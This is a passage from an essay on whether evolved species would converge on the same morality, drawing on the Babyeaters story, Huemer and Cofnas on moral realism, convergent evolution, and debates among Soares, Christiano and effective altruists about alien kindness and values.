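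Cofnas claims only to have shown that the liberal trend is no evidence for moral realism, not to have refuted it. His explanation works best for groups that could fight for themselves. Concern for animal welfare has also grown, though animals can't fight for themselves, so he has to rely on empathy to explain it.

A Babyeater child is in a similar position to an animal. Nearly all the children die before they could organise a rebellion, and the few who survive grow up to run the winnowing. No adult has a selfish reason to stop it, and empathy might not be enough to end it, since the parents already love their children. On Huemer's account, some thoughtful Babyeater should eventually notice that the winnowing is wrong, whether or not anyone gains from ending it.

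Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, agrees that Cofnas's history defeats Huemer's argument, but thinks it supports the view that moral truths are truths about how people can best achieve their own ends. The oppressed tend to revolt in the long run, so even oppressors have reason to treat them better, and societies gradually learn this. Arvan calls the view a form of realism, though not in the strict sense, because it makes what is right depend on what people want. It also offers little to victims who will never be able to revolt, so a Babyeater could probably accept it and keep eating children.

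### Having norms and agreeing about them

Flight evolved separately in unrelated animals, as did camera-like eyes in octopuses and vertebrates, and echolocation in bats and toothed whales. Biologists call this pattern convergent evolution. Arik Kershenbaum, a zoologist at Cambridge, applies this reasoning to other planets in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020). He argues that natural selection must work there as it does here. Social animals there would face familiar problems, such as whether a companion will return a favour, and he expects many of them to have evolved cooperation in response.

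Russell Powell's *Contingency and Convergence* (2020) is more cautious about what repeated evolution can show. Related animals may evolve the same trait because they inherited the same genes and way of developing, and such repetition reveals little about life that began elsewhere. Repetition in distant lineages, such as the separate evolution of complex brains in vertebrates, arthropods and octopuses, is better evidence. By contrast, a technological culture like the human one has appeared only once.

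Morality in the full human sense has also appeared only once, as far as anyone knows. Commenting on the 60-society study, the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that the need to cooperate cannot be the whole explanation of morality, because rats and dogs cooperate and respond differently to partners who don't, but presumably have no idea of right and wrong.

Even so, a social species that could talk about its members' behaviour would probably develop norms. A group whose members know in advance who gets what will fight less, and a member who can appeal to a shared rule may not need to be strong. This is a reason to expect evolved species to converge on having norms, but not on having the same ones. The Babyeaters, for example, have norms but do not share the human one about children.

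A norm of keeping agreements is a fairly safe guess, because cooperation benefits a species whatever its ancestry. But a rule for dividing food among members of the tribe could still exclude children, depending on who counts as a member. Punishment does not much narrow the range of rules a species might have, because it can keep almost any rule in place.

How a species reproduces could also affect its morality. Humans have few children and spend years on each, so parents who guard every child tend to leave more descendants. A species that has hundreds of young and always loses nearly all of them could not guard every one. Its members might still have strong duties to their families, but these could be to choose well among the young, or to raise the survivors, whoever their parents are.

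### Whether kindness is an accident

Kindness towards creatures that have nothing to offer in return could save the Babyeater children. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in "Niceness is unnatural" (2022) that humans acquired this kindness largely by accident. Our ancestors needed partners, and being sincerely nice was one way to attract and keep them, but a sufficiently clever animal could instead work out when cooperation would benefit it and cheat the rest of the time. Soares thinks humans became kind because of the particular conditions their ancestors lived in and the particular shortcuts evolution happened to find.

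Soares was mainly warning against the hope that artificial intelligence would turn out kind without special effort. His argument is weaker when applied to aliens, whose ancestors, like ours, would have needed partners and might have lacked the intelligence to calculate every favour. But it still shows that a species could be good at cooperating without being kind.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who disagreed with Soares in online discussions in 2023, thinks some kindness is less peculiar to humans than this suggests. People care at least slightly about what weaker creatures such as cows want, and will often give them something if it requires very little sacrifice. Christiano expects many other evolved species to have at least that much concern for the weak.

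The two may be closer than they seem, because a little kindness is enough only when sparing someone means giving up little. Many people who would never hurt a cow for fun still eat beef. A little kindness might lead a powerful species to leave humans a planet, but it would not save the Babyeaters' children, because the adults would have to give up what they value most to spare them.

Both men also reason from a single example, as the Babyeaters did in their stories about wise elders. Human kindness shows that kindness can evolve, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it does.

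### Whether reflection would bring species together

Species that began with different values might still come to agree by thinking about those values. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, have debated this because it affects how bad human extinction would be. If aliens would eventually fill the galaxy with the same good things that humans would, losing humanity would matter less.

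One participant in these debates thought it quite plausible that many minds, including some alien ones, would reach roughly the same values after enough reflection. When people reflect, they often come to views that their former selves would have found persuasive, and they tend to move towards the opinions of those who have thought longest. Human morality may also have begun as a way to raise more humans, yet people now care about many things that do not serve that purpose. A critic replied that humans already share many assumptions and copy one another, which could explain most of their agreement.

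The same participant put the odds at roughly 45 per cent that human values would converge with those of some aliens, 40 per cent that humans would not even converge with one another, and only 15 per cent that humans would converge among themselves but not with aliens. The last figure looks too low. The participant chose it because that outcome would require human minds to be unusually similar, but they probably are, since all humans share a gene pool.

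In another exchange, one side argued that if utilitarianism has some underlying logic, intelligent aliens should discover it just as they would discover mathematics. The other side replied that a utilitarian can't be certain of this. Even a one in five chance that the view is peculiar to humans would be a reason to prefer a future run by humans, unless aliens were better at finding moral truths.

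In their 2025 Forethought essay on convergence, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it unlikely that, even among humans, most people would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. They have more hope that some people would, and would then trade with the others. For instance, people who want to fill distant galaxies with happy lives could bargain with people who care only about what happens near home. Different species could bargain in the same way, as the Super Happy People tried to do with the Babyeaters. But parties to a bargain keep their own values, and each would go back to pursuing them if the other became too weak to matter.

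### What another species could show

If astronomers found two alien species living in peace under the same rules, it would matter what each had believed before they met, because the rules might be a bargain or one species might have copied the other. Better evidence for convergence would be several species that had never been in contact and all protected the weak. Five such species would be strong evidence, because if only half of all evolved species protected the weak, the chance that five independent ones would all do so is one in 32, or about 3 per cent.

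If these species had started with very different customs and given them up after long argument, Huemer would have a much stronger case than he can make from human history, because human reformers read one another's books and so did not reach their views independently.

The best evidence against the realist would be a species that killed its young as the Babyeaters do, and still approved of it after thousands of years in which its members knew exactly what the victims felt and could argue against the killing without risk. A realist could still say that the species might change its mind given more time, but could no longer attribute its approval to ignorance or fear.

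Humans' treatment of farm animals, which cannot vote or revolt, could provide some evidence sooner. If people protect the animals only when doing so requires little sacrifice, that is roughly what Cofnas would predict from self-interest and limited empathy. If people gave up something they valued highly because they became convinced that the animals' suffering counted, that would support Huemer's account, although strong empathy could produce the same result. Cheap artificial meat would spoil the test, because people could then stop killing animals without giving anything up.
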